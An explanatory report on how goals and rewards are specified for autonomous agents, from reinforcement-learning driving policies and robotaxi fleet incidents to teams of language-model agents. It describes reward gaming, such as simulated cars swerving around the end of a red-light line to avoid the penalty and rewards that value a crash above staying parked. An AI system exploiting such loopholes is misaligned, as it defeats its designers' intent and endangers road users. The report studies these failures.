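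This is the difference reward applied to a road. A city can get the same result from selfish drivers by charging a toll at each bridge worth 22.5 minutes of their time. A driver who crosses both bridges then spends 45 minutes traveling and pays the equivalent of another 45, while everyone else spends 67.5 minutes and pays the equivalent of 22.5. Either way, the total is equivalent to 90 minutes, which is worse than the 80 minutes drivers spent before the toll. Drivers come out ahead only if the city returns the toll money to them, which is worth about 25.3 minutes each. Closing the shortcut would be much simpler and would bring the average travel time back to 65 minutes.

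### One considerate fleet among selfish drivers

Suppose one company controls 1,000 of the 4,000 cars and everybody else minimises their own travel time. The table shows the results of three objectives the company could choose.

| What the company minimises | Its cars on the shortcut | Its passengers' average, minutes | Everyone else's time, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each car's own time | 1,000 | 80 | 80 |
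| The average over its own cars | 500 | 78.75 | 75 |
| The average over all drivers | 0 | 80 | 70 |

The fleet with the most altruistic objective saves its own passengers no time, but everyone else arrives ten minutes earlier. A fleet that optimizes only for its own customers still helps other people a little, because it keeps its cars from crowding one another on the bridges.

RouteRL, a route-choice simulator from the research project COeXISTENCE, lets an experimenter assign objectives to autonomous cars. Simulated human drivers minimise their own travel time. An autonomous car minimises a weighted sum of its own travel time, its group's average, the other group's average and the average over everybody. For a *selfish* car, all the weight is on its own time. For a *social* car, half is on its own time and half on everybody's average. A *malicious* car has a weight of −1 on the other group's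 average, so it does best when that group is delayed most. RouteRL also has altruistic, collaborative and competitive settings.

A malicious fleet would send every car over both bridges, because that slows the other drivers most. Selfish cars also cross both, so someone watching the traffic couldn't tell whether the fleet was malicious or selfish.

The social reward is also weaker than its name suggests. When all 4,000 drivers take the shortcut, a car that switches to a motorway loses 5 minutes and saves the others about 40 in total. The net saving of 35 minutes lowers the average over all 4,000 drivers by about half a second. The social reward weights the car's own time and the average equally, so the 5-minute loss outweighs the half-second gain and the car stays on the shortcut. An altruistic car, which counts only the average, would switch, but it would have to learn to do so from a half-second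 change in a number that thousands of other drivers also affect. Agents have the same difficulty when each receives the whole team score. A car that counted the total delay it causes, as the toll does, would avoid both problems.

### Rewards that prefer a crash to a parked car

Travel time is easy to measure, but driving well also involves obeying the law, saving fuel, keeping passengers comfortable and not frightening cyclists. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that the right balance depends on whose interests count and on the local driving culture. They found no research on how to measure whether one driving objective suits the people affected better than another.

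They could still look for plain mistakes. They reviewed 19 papers that trained driving programs by reinforcement learning, ten of them in detail, and developed eight checks. Failing any of the first four means that something is wrong with the reward:

1. It pays for a way of driving instead of the result.
2. It ranks two drives differently from how people would.
3. It tolerates more risk than people accept.
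4. It has a loophole that agents learn to use.

The other four are warning signs: a missing goal, the same goal counted twice, a reward tuned by trial and error until the trained car looked right, and an incomplete description of the problem.

Most of the published rewards failed each of the first three checks. To test the ranking, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes partway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Anyone would prefer the parked car, but most of the rewards they tested gave the crash a higher score. It is easy to write such a reward by accident. If a car earns 1 point per metre and loses 100 for a crash, a drive that ends in a crash after 500 metres scores 400, while staying parked scores 0.

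The check on risk is to calculate how often a car would have to crash before parking scored higher than driving. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, according to figures cited in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). If a car earns 1 point per kilometre, the crash penalty would have to be about 829,000 points for parking to score higher than driving worse than that average. With a penalty of 100 points, which may look large to a designer, driving would score higher than parking even if the car crashed every 101 km.

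Rewarding a particular way of driving was the most common fault that could be found just by reading the papers. At least 13 of the 19 papers used rewards for behaviour such as steering straight, keeping to the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a weaving driver. Potential-based shaping would avoid this danger. Knox and colleagues recommend that designers use a method with that kind of guarantee and keep any hints separate from the true reward.

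Newer rewards are often simpler, and some pass the parked-car test. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) gives a car +1 for reaching its destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Parking therefore scores higher than crashing, as it should. But the reward still favors absurdly risky driving over parking. A car that crashes with probability p and otherwise arrives averages 1 − 2p, so driving scores higher than parking even if the car crashes on 49 trips out of 100. The trained cars crash far less often than that, presumably because they can usually avoid a collision in the simulator without much reducing their chance of arriving. The reward would be dangerous in situations where safety and arrival conflict.

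The measures researchers use to judge finished systems have changed too. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) scores a drive as zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal, so comfort can't make up for a crash. But a car that waits safely behind an obstruction until time runs out also scores zero. For drives that succeed, 80% of the score depends on keeping straight and central in the lane.

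### Road rules that nobody wrote

A designer might hope not to write down the rules of the road at all. Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, trained simulated cars with a reward that didn't mention lanes, traffic lights or right of way. A car gets +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for hitting something or leaving the road, with small penalties for jerky driving and for the distance still to go. Both cars in a collision lose the same, whoever caused it. (This reward only just passes the parked-car test. Before discounting, a car that never moves loses 1 point in distance penalties, about as much as one that crashes immediately.)

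In an experiment by Pal and colleagues, cars had to cross a four-way junction with a traffic light, each along a fixed straight path. The cars saw the light as one of three numbers, and nothing indicated which number meant "stop". A car that trained alone ignored the light, since it had no other cars to avoid. When the researchers trained more cars together, the cars ran red lights less often. The cars also obeyed the light more when a share of their distance sensor readings was randomly blanked. A car with poor sight does better to rely on the signal, while one that can see everything may be able to cross safely on red.

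To study lanes, the researchers let the cars choose their own paths. When there were few cars, they circled the junction as if it were a roundabout. With more cars, they kept to one side of the road, and eight cars with perfect sensors crossed in two separate lanes on the right. Cars also followed lanes more consistently when their sensors lost 25% or 50% of their readings. At 75%, the sensors detected too little for training to work well.

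The rules appeared when the road was crowded enough for cars to get in each other's way and when the cars couldn't see well enough to improvise. These are also good reasons for human drivers to have road rules.

Besides the reward, however, the designers had supplied the traffic light and, in that experiment, fixed the cars' paths. All the cars ran the same policy, so their conventions could hardly clash. The conventions were also arbitrary, so after each training run the researchers had to watch the cars to work out which number they treated as red. That would be acceptable for a closed fleet in a depot, but not on a public street.

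### Nine thousand years of practice

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple took training without human examples much further. Their simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 road users in a world and gives them random destinations. One neural network controls all of them, including cyclists and pedestrians, and learns by *self-play*, in which agents interact with copies of themselves. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors.

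The reward is the sum of nine terms. A car earns reward for reaching its waypoints and destination, keeping to its lane and moving forward. It loses reward for colliding (especially at high speed), leaving the road, accelerating harshly, reversing and crossing a stop line at a red light. The last term is a small penalty for every moment that passes, which the designers switch off while the car is stationary so that it will wait at junctions.

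The designers drew the weights at random for every car in every episode, so they didn't have to settle exactly how much each term should count. One network therefore learned many driving styles, from cautious driving to, in rare cases, driving against the traffic, and a user can choose a style afterwards by setting the weights. Because the designers gave each car only its own weights, the network also learned to cope with neighbours whose priorities it couldn't see. To make those neighbours less dependable, the team had up to 5% of cars occasionally fail to see others, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

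Some of the good behaviour comes from the simulated world rather than the reward. The agents maximise a discounted total, so if a red light is long enough, they do better to run it and incur the penalty. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept red lights to 10 seconds or less in training, so that waiting was better for cars with a high enough penalty. They report that the trained cars also waited at much longer lights in later tests.

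They tested one trained policy on three established benchmarks without further training, and it beat the previous best result on each. On Waymax, which uses scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The team reviewed them all and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In a long simulation where every car ran a copy of the policy set to prioritise safety, each car drove an average of more than 3 million km between incidents, equivalent to 17.5 years of continuous driving.

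Comparing the simulated cars' 3 million km with the 829,000 km between human crashes doesn't mean much. The simulated cars share the road only with other versions of themselves, and a program gives them the positions of nearby cars, so they never make perception errors. The 3 million km figure measures how well the copies drive among one another.

The benchmarks are a better test because they include unfamiliar drivers, but those drivers behave rather simply. Waymax and another benchmark, nuPlan, start each scene from recorded human traffic, then control the other vehicles with a formula for following the car ahead. Distelzweig and colleagues found that a planner can score competitively on the usual nuPlan test just by following its lane and checking for collisions. *CaRL* (2025) reports a score of 93.1 on that test, against Gigaflow's 93.8, for a planner trained without self-play and on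 a thousandth of the data.

The benchmarks also define good driving differently. CARLA, the third benchmark, penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan ignores red lights and strongly rewards progress. The policy did well on both, which counts in its favour. But a company that wanted to know whether its cars drove acceptably would still have to decide which definition to use.

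### What copies learn about one another

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained cars in a similar way on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to put one on the road. Their two models did much worse than Gigaflow's, scoring 29 and 30 out of 100 on one set of CARLA routes, compared with 93. Their networks were about a tenth of the size and had 57 and 630 years of simulated practice, not 9,500, so their failures don't prove that self-play can't work. The failures do show which parts of good driving the reward didn't specify.

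The red-light violations are a good example of specification failure. The simulator represents a light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and a car is penalised if it crosses the line on red. Some cars learned to swing into the oncoming lane and drive around the end of the line. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 violations the researchers examined. Most of the rest came from a difference in definitions. Unlike the training reward, CARLA penalises a car that has crossed the line but hasn't fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

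Sisask and colleagues tested how cars give way by placing one on a main road and another on a side road with a yield line, timed so that they would collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions in 63 such scenes, but in 59% of them the car on the main road gave way when the car on the side road should have. Hiding the lines changed the outcome in only one scene. The cars had a convention for who goes first, perhaps based on speed or distance, but it did not depend on the road markings.

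This convention works perfectly between copies. It could easily fail with a human on the main road, who would expect the other car to wait, while that car might pull out, relying on the human to brake. In CARLA, the cars sometimes got stuck when they met vehicles that weren't copies of them. A car would pull out to overtake as another vehicle came towards it, both would brake in time, and then neither would do anything to resolve the situation, like the two cars at the narrow passage. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their cars rely too heavily on the cooperation of other vehicles.

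Pedestrians fared somewhere in between. When one was waiting at a crossing, the car stopped in 39% of scenes. When one was already crossing, the car usually passed behind them, but in 15% of scenes it passed in front. The reward had no term giving pedestrians priority.

As in Gigaflow, each car had a randomly chosen penalty for collisions. In the training records, pairs that included a car with a penalty below a tenth of the maximum were about 19% of all pairs but accounted for 49% of collisions. The other car's penalty made little difference, so a high penalty gives a car only limited protection from one with a low penalty.

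Distelzweig and colleagues tested more systematically how cars trained by self-play handle drivers they had not trained with. They picked 1,000 of the most interactive scenes from Waymo's recordings and put different kinds of traffic in them. The scores below are out of 100. The rule-based planner rates a set of candidate paths and follows the best one.

| Car under test | Among self-play cars | Among rule-following cars | Among replayed humans |
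|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by self-play | 59.5 | 46.7 | 38.8 |
| Rule-based planner | 29.1 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| Trained to imitate human driving | 33.3 | 27.7 | 37.7 |

They conclude that the self-play car is overfitted to its training partners. These scores support that only partly. The rule-based planner never trained with anybody, yet it also had its lowest score among replayed humans, losing 29% where the self-play car lost 35%. Some of the drop must therefore come from harder traffic, since replayed cars never react to anyone. The imitator's result is stronger evidence, because it alone did better among replayed humans than among self-play cars. The self-play car still had the highest score in all three kinds of traffic, though only barely among the humans.

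### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues (2026), who include Gigaflow author Eugene Vinitsky, think Gigaflow's nine terms require too much manual tuning. They note that a self-play car given only a goal and a penalty for crashing might just as well learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. A designer can forbid these behaviors one at a time as they appear, but Cornelisse and colleagues suggest making the car compatible with people by showing it some normal driving instead.

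Their method has two stages. They first train a small network τ to imitate recorded driving, and then freeze it. A new policy π learns by self-play with the simple +1 and −1 reward, but pays an extra penalty, multiplied by a chosen weight λ, for departing from the imitator:

D(τ‖π) = Σ τ(a) · ln(τ(a)/π(a)), summed over the possible actions a.

Suppose the imitator waits at a junction with probability 0.9 and goes with probability 0.1. A policy that waits with probability 0.8 has a penalty of about 0.04, while one that waits with probability 0.1 has a penalty of about 1.76. The policy can still go if the reward is high enough. So the recorded driving mostly affects the choice between options with about equal reward, which is the choice a convention has to settle.

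The cars were tested in 10,000 new scenes among replayed human traffic. Cars trained by self-play alone caused a collision in 2.1% of the scenes. Adding 30 minutes of recorded human driving to the training reduced this to 0.7%, compared with 1.6% for a leading imitation method that used the full 52 days of recordings. The collisions were also milder with human data. The share that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, the level above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

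The improvement has limits. Cars with ten minutes of recordings had more collisions in total, although they were at fault in fewer. Cars with 30 minutes of data left the road in 1.4% of scenes, compared with 0.6% for cars with none. In the 200 most difficult scenes, even the improved cars caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8% of cases. Because the replayed drivers can't respond, the test doesn't show whether a person would have understood what the car was about to do.

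*SPACeR* (2025) has the same aim but uses a large model of human driving to reward human-like driving during self-play. Cornelisse and colleagues note that this model was trained on all 500,000 of Waymo's scenes and takes a lot of compute to run. If half an hour of driving data is enough, a city could collect its own.

It is unclear what human drivers are optimising, if anything. A discounted reward makes a car hurry because arriving is worth more the sooner it happens, whereas people usually just want to arrive in a reasonable time. Cars trained by self-play finished their scenes in 3.8 seconds on average, and adding human data slowed them to 6.4 seconds. Cornelisse and colleagues describe this as *satisficing*, an idea that requirements engineers use for goals such as comfort. A designer could give the car a deadline instead of a discounted reward, but would then have to define a reasonable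 time for every situation.

Other parts of human driving are hard even to define. Sisask and colleagues say they haven't found a general way to determine whether a car yielded at a line, so they can't penalise a car for driving on when it should have waited. They too suggest learning from human examples.

Specifying the goal with examples is imprecise in a different way, because someone has to choose whose driving to copy. The 30 minutes of examples came from American roads. They recorded the paths of the self-driving cars that filmed each scene, which the researchers considered the best-quality data, so the driving may not have been purely human. The most human-like car is also not necessarily the safest. The imitation method trained on all of Waymo's data scored highest for realism, at 0.755 against 0.725 for self-play with human data, but it caused more than twice as many collisions. A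 designer who wants a car that people can predict and that rarely crashes has to decide how much of one goal to give up for the other.

### One steady car in a traffic jam

Human drivers aren't always a good model, either. In *Dissipation of Stop-and-Go Waves via Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Stern and colleagues (2018) put 22 cars on a 260-metre circular track, which left each less than 12 metres of road. Nothing blocked the track, and the drivers only had to follow the car in front safely. But before long some were stopping while others sped up, and the jam travelled backwards around the circle. If each driver brakes slightly harder than the one ahead, a small slowdown grows as it passes from car to car.

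The researchers then had a computer control the speed of one of the 22 cars. The computer aimed for a steady speed close to the group's average and slowed the car only when the gap in front became too short. The waves faded, hard braking almost disappeared in the best run, and the cars together used up to about 40% less fuel. The steady car lost nothing by leaving a gap, because cars can't overtake on a single-lane circle, so they all have the same average speed.

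A highway has several lanes, and other drivers move into gaps. In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium of universities, carmakers and public agencies tested the idea in rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, using 100 cars with modified cruise control. Some of them used a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Its reward penalised fuel use and harsh acceleration, and the designers also set minimum and maximum gaps to the vehicle ahead. Without those limits, a car rewarded mainly for saving fuel learns to stop in the middle of the highway, because stopping uses the least fuel.

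Cameras along the road recorded the surrounding traffic, and the researchers used the vehicles' speeds to estimate everyone's fuel use. Their early analysis suggested savings of roughly 15 to 20% near the controlled cars. This estimate is much less certain than the track result, where they could compare the same drivers with and without the controller. Highway traffic differs from one morning to the next, and the controlled cars may have been in calmer traffic to begin with.

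The designers also based the reward partly on the fuel used by the human drivers behind the car. Otherwise the car could have learned to save its own fuel by making those drivers use more.

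## What robotaxi fleets have shown on public streets

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026). Waymo owns the cars and can update their software within days.

A robotaxi company needs goals at two levels. An inspector can check a *vehicle-level goal*, such as stopping at red lights or not hitting anyone, by following a single car. A *fleet-level goal* concerns all the cars together, such as limiting how many stand in traffic lanes at once or leaving room for a fire engine to pass. Cars can meet every vehicle-level goal while the fleet fails a fleet-level one, as happened during a power cut in San Francisco.

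### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation of PG&E, the local electricity company, cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo reported in a filing to the state regulator that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. On the day of a large power outage in 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post Waymo published three days later. But a car that is unsure about an intersection can also ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The worker sends advice without taking control, and the car then normally carries on, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution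 when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages.

Few cars needed help in the early hours. A Waymo product director told a city hearing, covered by The Voice of San Francisco, that by evening the cars were meeting more dark intersections and sending more requests for help. The requests peaked together and caused a backlog, so some cars waited much longer than usual for an answer. They waited in intersections and traffic lanes, blocking other drivers and, in places, other Waymos.

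Mayor Daniel Lurie heard that some Waymo cars were in the way of emergency vehicles and phoned the company's chief executive to ask that the cars come off the road. Waymo suspended the service, directed the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Tow trucks worked for hours before the service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

The county transportation authority, SFCTA, lists at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and robotaxis blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

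The number of stalled cars is less certain. SFCTA's figure is over 1,500, although Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city. The authority may have counted every stop, and one car can stop several times in an evening. Waymo acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed emergency crews, but gave regulators no total for stalled cars at a conference in January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

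### How a short question becomes a long wait

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such a queue can grow. Suppose a fleet has 500 cars and 20 remote workers, who each answer one request a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends a request every 100 minutes of driving. The fleet therefore sends about five requests a minute, and roughly five cars are waiting at any time.

During a blackout, each car sends a request after every 10 minutes of driving. If all 500 cars were moving, they would send 50 requests a minute, but the staff can answer only 20. The queue grows until 300 cars are stopped. The other 200 then send 20 requests a minute, which the staff can keep up with, so the queue stops growing. Each stopped car waits 15 minutes for an answer that takes one minute to give. A tenfold increase in how often moving cars send requests has therefore led to a sixtyfold increase in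 the number of cars stopped in the street.

A tester who sent just one of these cars through a blacked-out district would find nothing wrong, because the remote staff would answer it within a minute. The failure comes from the cars' interaction, as it did with the charging robots, except that the cars overload the remote staff instead of a circuit. A few days after the blackout, Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly told Fortune (2025) that the cars' trouble looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

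In the example, doubling the staff would reduce the number of stopped cars from 300 to 100, and so would halving how often each car asks for help. Waymo announced a remedy of the second kind, a software update that gives every car information about regional outages so that it can cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for police and fire crews.

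Fewer requests also mean that cars cross more intersections without a check by remote staff. Mass Transit describes the choice as one between playing it safe at the risk of obstructing traffic, and driving through so that others can move. How good the tradeoff is depends on how often the remote staff used to answer "no", a number missing from Waymo's post. If they almost never did, the checks caused a lot of delay and added very little safety.

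### Robotaxis behind robotaxis

More staff or fewer questions would shorten the queue but might not clear a street that had already jammed. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who writes on automated driving, noticed in pictures of the evening that some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he points out that workers may then have to release particular cars before others. He thinks this may be difficult for a company that treats each car as independent rather than part of a larger system.

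Suppose car B is stuck behind car A, and B's request reached the queue first. A worker who handles requests in order of arrival gives B permission to go, but B can't move. By the time A gets its answer, the traffic may have changed enough that B has to send another request. A worker with a map of all the stopped cars would see that A should be answered first. If four cars stand around a block and each obstructs the next, no order of answers helps. None of them could move even with permission, so somebody would have to reverse one or tow it away.

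Smith was speculating about Waymo's system from outside the company, and he also offered other explanations. The outage might have cut the wireless link, or the cars might have rejected the advice they received. Poor sorting of requests might also have made delays longer than a staff shortage alone would have. In its later account, Waymo confirmed the backlog but didn't explain how it sorted the requests or say whether cars lost their connection.

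Smith also sees a problem in how engineers define a safe stop. Under SAE J3016, the standard that sorts automated cars into levels, a car that can't continue should reach a "minimal risk condition". Smith has argued for four years that this term needs a minimum standard. He says a car that pauses in a moving lane where a human driver wouldn't arguably belongs in a lower level, where a person must be ready to take over. A stricter definition would move part of the fleet's problem back into each car's objective. If a car can find a space at the kerb and pulls over before it sends a request, it blocks hardly anyone while it waits.

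The table shows how the two levels of goal could differ in a few situations. The wording is illustrative and isn't Waymo's.

| Situation | Goal for each car | Goal for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights go dark | Cross only when it is clear, and ask if unsure | Never have more cars waiting than the staff can release in two minutes |
| Fire crews are on their way | Make way for a fire engine | Keep one route to the fire free of stopped cars |
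| A crowd leaves a big event | Take the passenger home | Stay out of streets where cars are likely to get stuck |

A car cannot tell from its own cameras whether the fleet is meeting a goal in the last column. Somebody has to watch the total and be able to refuse rides or withdraw cars when it gets too high. Waymo eventually did this by suspending its service, but only after cars had blocked streets.

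The blackout was foreseeable. "California loses power all the time," the robotics professor Missy Cummings told Axios. Waymo had given its cars a reasonable rule for dark traffic signals, but its procedures weren't adequate for so many cars needing help at once. An earthquake could be worse, since it could also damage roads and phone networks. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand some proof that the company can handle an earthquake.

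### A July traffic jam and a standoff in Miami Beach

Waymos blocked San Francisco streets again on 4 July 2026, as crowds left the city's fireworks displays. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes lines of stopped cars, some in the middle of intersections full of pedestrians. Witnesses said that cars sat still for as long as 20 minutes, and Waymo employees and the fire department took hours to reach and clear them.

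Trock writes that the batteries "apparently" ran out. If so, the fleet's dispatching may be at fault, because somebody or some program sent cars with too little charge into predictable evening traffic. But an overloaded phone network or another backlog of requests could produce much the same scene, and viewers can't tell these causes apart from videos of stationary cars.

Even less is known about a Miami Beach incident reported in August 2026, which looks much like the case of the two cars at the narrow passage. Miami New Times describes a 21-second video in which two Waymos face each other at an intersection, both apparently trying to turn. Neither moves, and traffic builds up behind one of them. Then one of the Waymos turns right.

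The video is consistent with each car waiting for the other, but the cars may also have been waiting for remote staff, and one of them may have moved because staff had answered. The newspaper couldn't establish when the incident happened, and Waymo did not immediately reply to it. If the cars were yielding to each other, a tie-breaking convention would fix the problem, since Waymo controls both of them.

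### A repair for school buses

Waymo's experience with school buses is a warning about relying on updates to correct a rough goal as problems appear, though a company that can update its whole fleet within days might reasonably start that way. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymos stopped for such a bus and then drove on before the bus had finished its stop.

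Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The cars also had a rule against holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release in August changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way.

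The rule about priority vehicles had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. In rulebook terms, it ranked above staying put for a school bus, but the ranking did no harm until a change to the prediction software in August brought the two rules into conflict. A reviewer who checked only that change would not have looked at the rules.

Waymo reversed the priority with an update that reached all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. It also said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports.

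The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more violations in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district's total had reached 24 by the middle of January, with the latest on 12 January. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing it. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, although a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation.

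NHTSA hasn't yet said why the violations continued. The update may not have done what Waymo intended, or it may have removed one cause and left others. The filing describes only one cause, a car moving off to avoid holding up a bus. The law forbids passing the bus whatever the cause, so tests of a repair should check whether cars still pass it, not just whether the old cause is gone.

### Closed freeway lanes

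Waymo had a similar experience on freeways in 2026. On 11 and 19 April, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had better precautions in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It started updating its software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June.

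These dates come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), in which Waymo says the cars in the May events may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. If avoiding a hazard in its own lane ranks above staying out of a closed lane, a car may steer through a gap in the cones to avoid the hazard. As with the school buses, the repair included changing the rules' order of priority.

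The entries resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, takes the numbers from Waymo's new recall documents, which list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways, calling its cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department said that the November incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and despite the corrections Waymo made after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. (Potter dates one of them, in which three cars entered a closure near Burlingame, to 5 November, so it may be separate from the three entries of 9 November, or one of the dates may be wrong.)

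Waymo then stopped driving on freeways across the United States, and on 19 November it filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents. At the end of the month its cars were still off freeways while it worked on a lasting remedy.

These closed-lane errors are mainly failures of single vehicles. A tester could expect to reproduce them with one robotaxi and a row of cones. Seven cars made the mistake on one day in May, but that doesn't show that they influenced one another. They ran the same software, so whatever misled one was likely to mislead the others.

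The fleet can still help, because if the first car to enter a closure triggers a warning, the others can avoid the road without recognising the cones themselves. Waymo's remedy in June took a step towards this, with better information about planned construction zones and more remote assistance for cars that enter one. A warning system wouldn't make any car better at recognising cones, so the first car would still be at risk.

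On 6 November, highway police were running a *traffic break* on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, in which patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. A Waymo tried to get past, briefly using the shoulder, until an officer swerved in front of it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break as a driver confused him, but he slowed down because he could guess what the police wanted. The weaving is a signal to other drivers, but the Waymo seems to have treated the patrol car as a slow vehicle to overtake.

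### An officer out of sight

Waymo's other recall of 19 November concerns intersections where police direct traffic by hand. It followed a crash on 8 May 2026, which AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes based on the recall filing. A robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

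Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces Waymo's report of a crash in Austin that month. It is probably the same crash, but the published version omits the day. The other car had entered the intersection because an officer directed it to. The Waymo was moving at 8 mph and slowed to give way, but the cars still collided. Nobody reported an injury, and tow trucks removed both cars.

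This crash did depend on how the vehicles interacted. The officer told the Waymo to stay and the second driver to go, and each instruction was safe only if both obeyed. The second driver had good reason to expect the Waymo to stay where it was. If the officer had stopped the second car too, the Waymo would have crossed without harm and nobody would have noticed a fault. A test at an intersection with no officer and no other traffic would not have revealed the fault either.

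An officer who is out of sight may still be holding the car back, may have just waved it on, or may have left. Heng's condition is useful here because the car's view can be the same in all three cases. Staying put is the safe choice, but if the officer has left, a car that waits for a signal will never move. A sensible rule is to keep following the last instruction until there is good evidence that it no longer applies, but somebody has to decide what counts as good evidence. Waymo finished installing its own solution on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

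### Few crashes and blocked streets

Waymo says that its driverless cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer serious ones. The company computed these figures itself, and they depend on which human driving it uses for comparison. If the figures are right, people who ride in a Waymo or cross the road in front of one are safer than they would be with a human driver, but this is still compatible with everything that happened during the blackout.

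A crash rate is crashes divided by miles driven, so a car that stands in an intersection for an hour doesn't change it, however many people are stuck behind the car. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the autumn's closed-lane incidents, so those don't raise the rate either. The rate measures a vehicle-level goal, and a low rate is evidence that the cars are meeting it.

An average also hides whether failures come one at a time or all together. Imagine 1,000 cars, each of which blocks a lane for one hour in every 1,000. If they do this independently, about one car is blocking a lane at any given time, and most people in the city never notice. If they all do it in the same hour, no lanes are blocked for 999 hours and then 1,000 are blocked at once. The average is the same in both cases. Human drivers get confused in a blackout too, but copies of one program are much more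 likely to all react in the same way.

The crash rate is also little help in predicting what will happen as the fleet grows. Waymo wrote after the blackout that it was refining its confirmation checks "to match our current scale". A hundred cars with the same checks and the same crash rate might have had hardly any delay that evening.

To know how a fleet affects its traffic, a city therefore needs other measures, such as the total time the fleet's cars spend stopped in traffic lanes on the worst day of the year, or the longest delay they cause to an ambulance. Only the company is well placed to calculate the total stopped time. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, told the state regulator that the city's own records can't fully show how robotaxis affected its emergency services that night, and it had to rely partly on data from Waymo.

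## Giving teams of language-model agents their goals in words

Language-model agents accept ordinary language, so the designer of a team can describe the job much as a manager would in an email, and seldom writes a reward or a formula. This takes little effort but gives the agents only a rough goal.

ChatDev, an open-source program that imitates a software company, is a typical example. A user types a request for a program, such as a two-player chess game. ChatDev starts several copies of a language model and gives each a prompt that describes its role, such as chief executive, programmer, reviewer or tester. The work passes through design, coding and testing. At each step, two agents talk until one writes an agreed marker that ends the conversation.

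The specification of such a team usually has five parts. The wording in the table is illustrative.

| Part | Typical wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Write a chess game for two players" | Whether castling has to work |
| Role | "You are the reviewer. Check the code" | Whether to read the code, run it or play a game |
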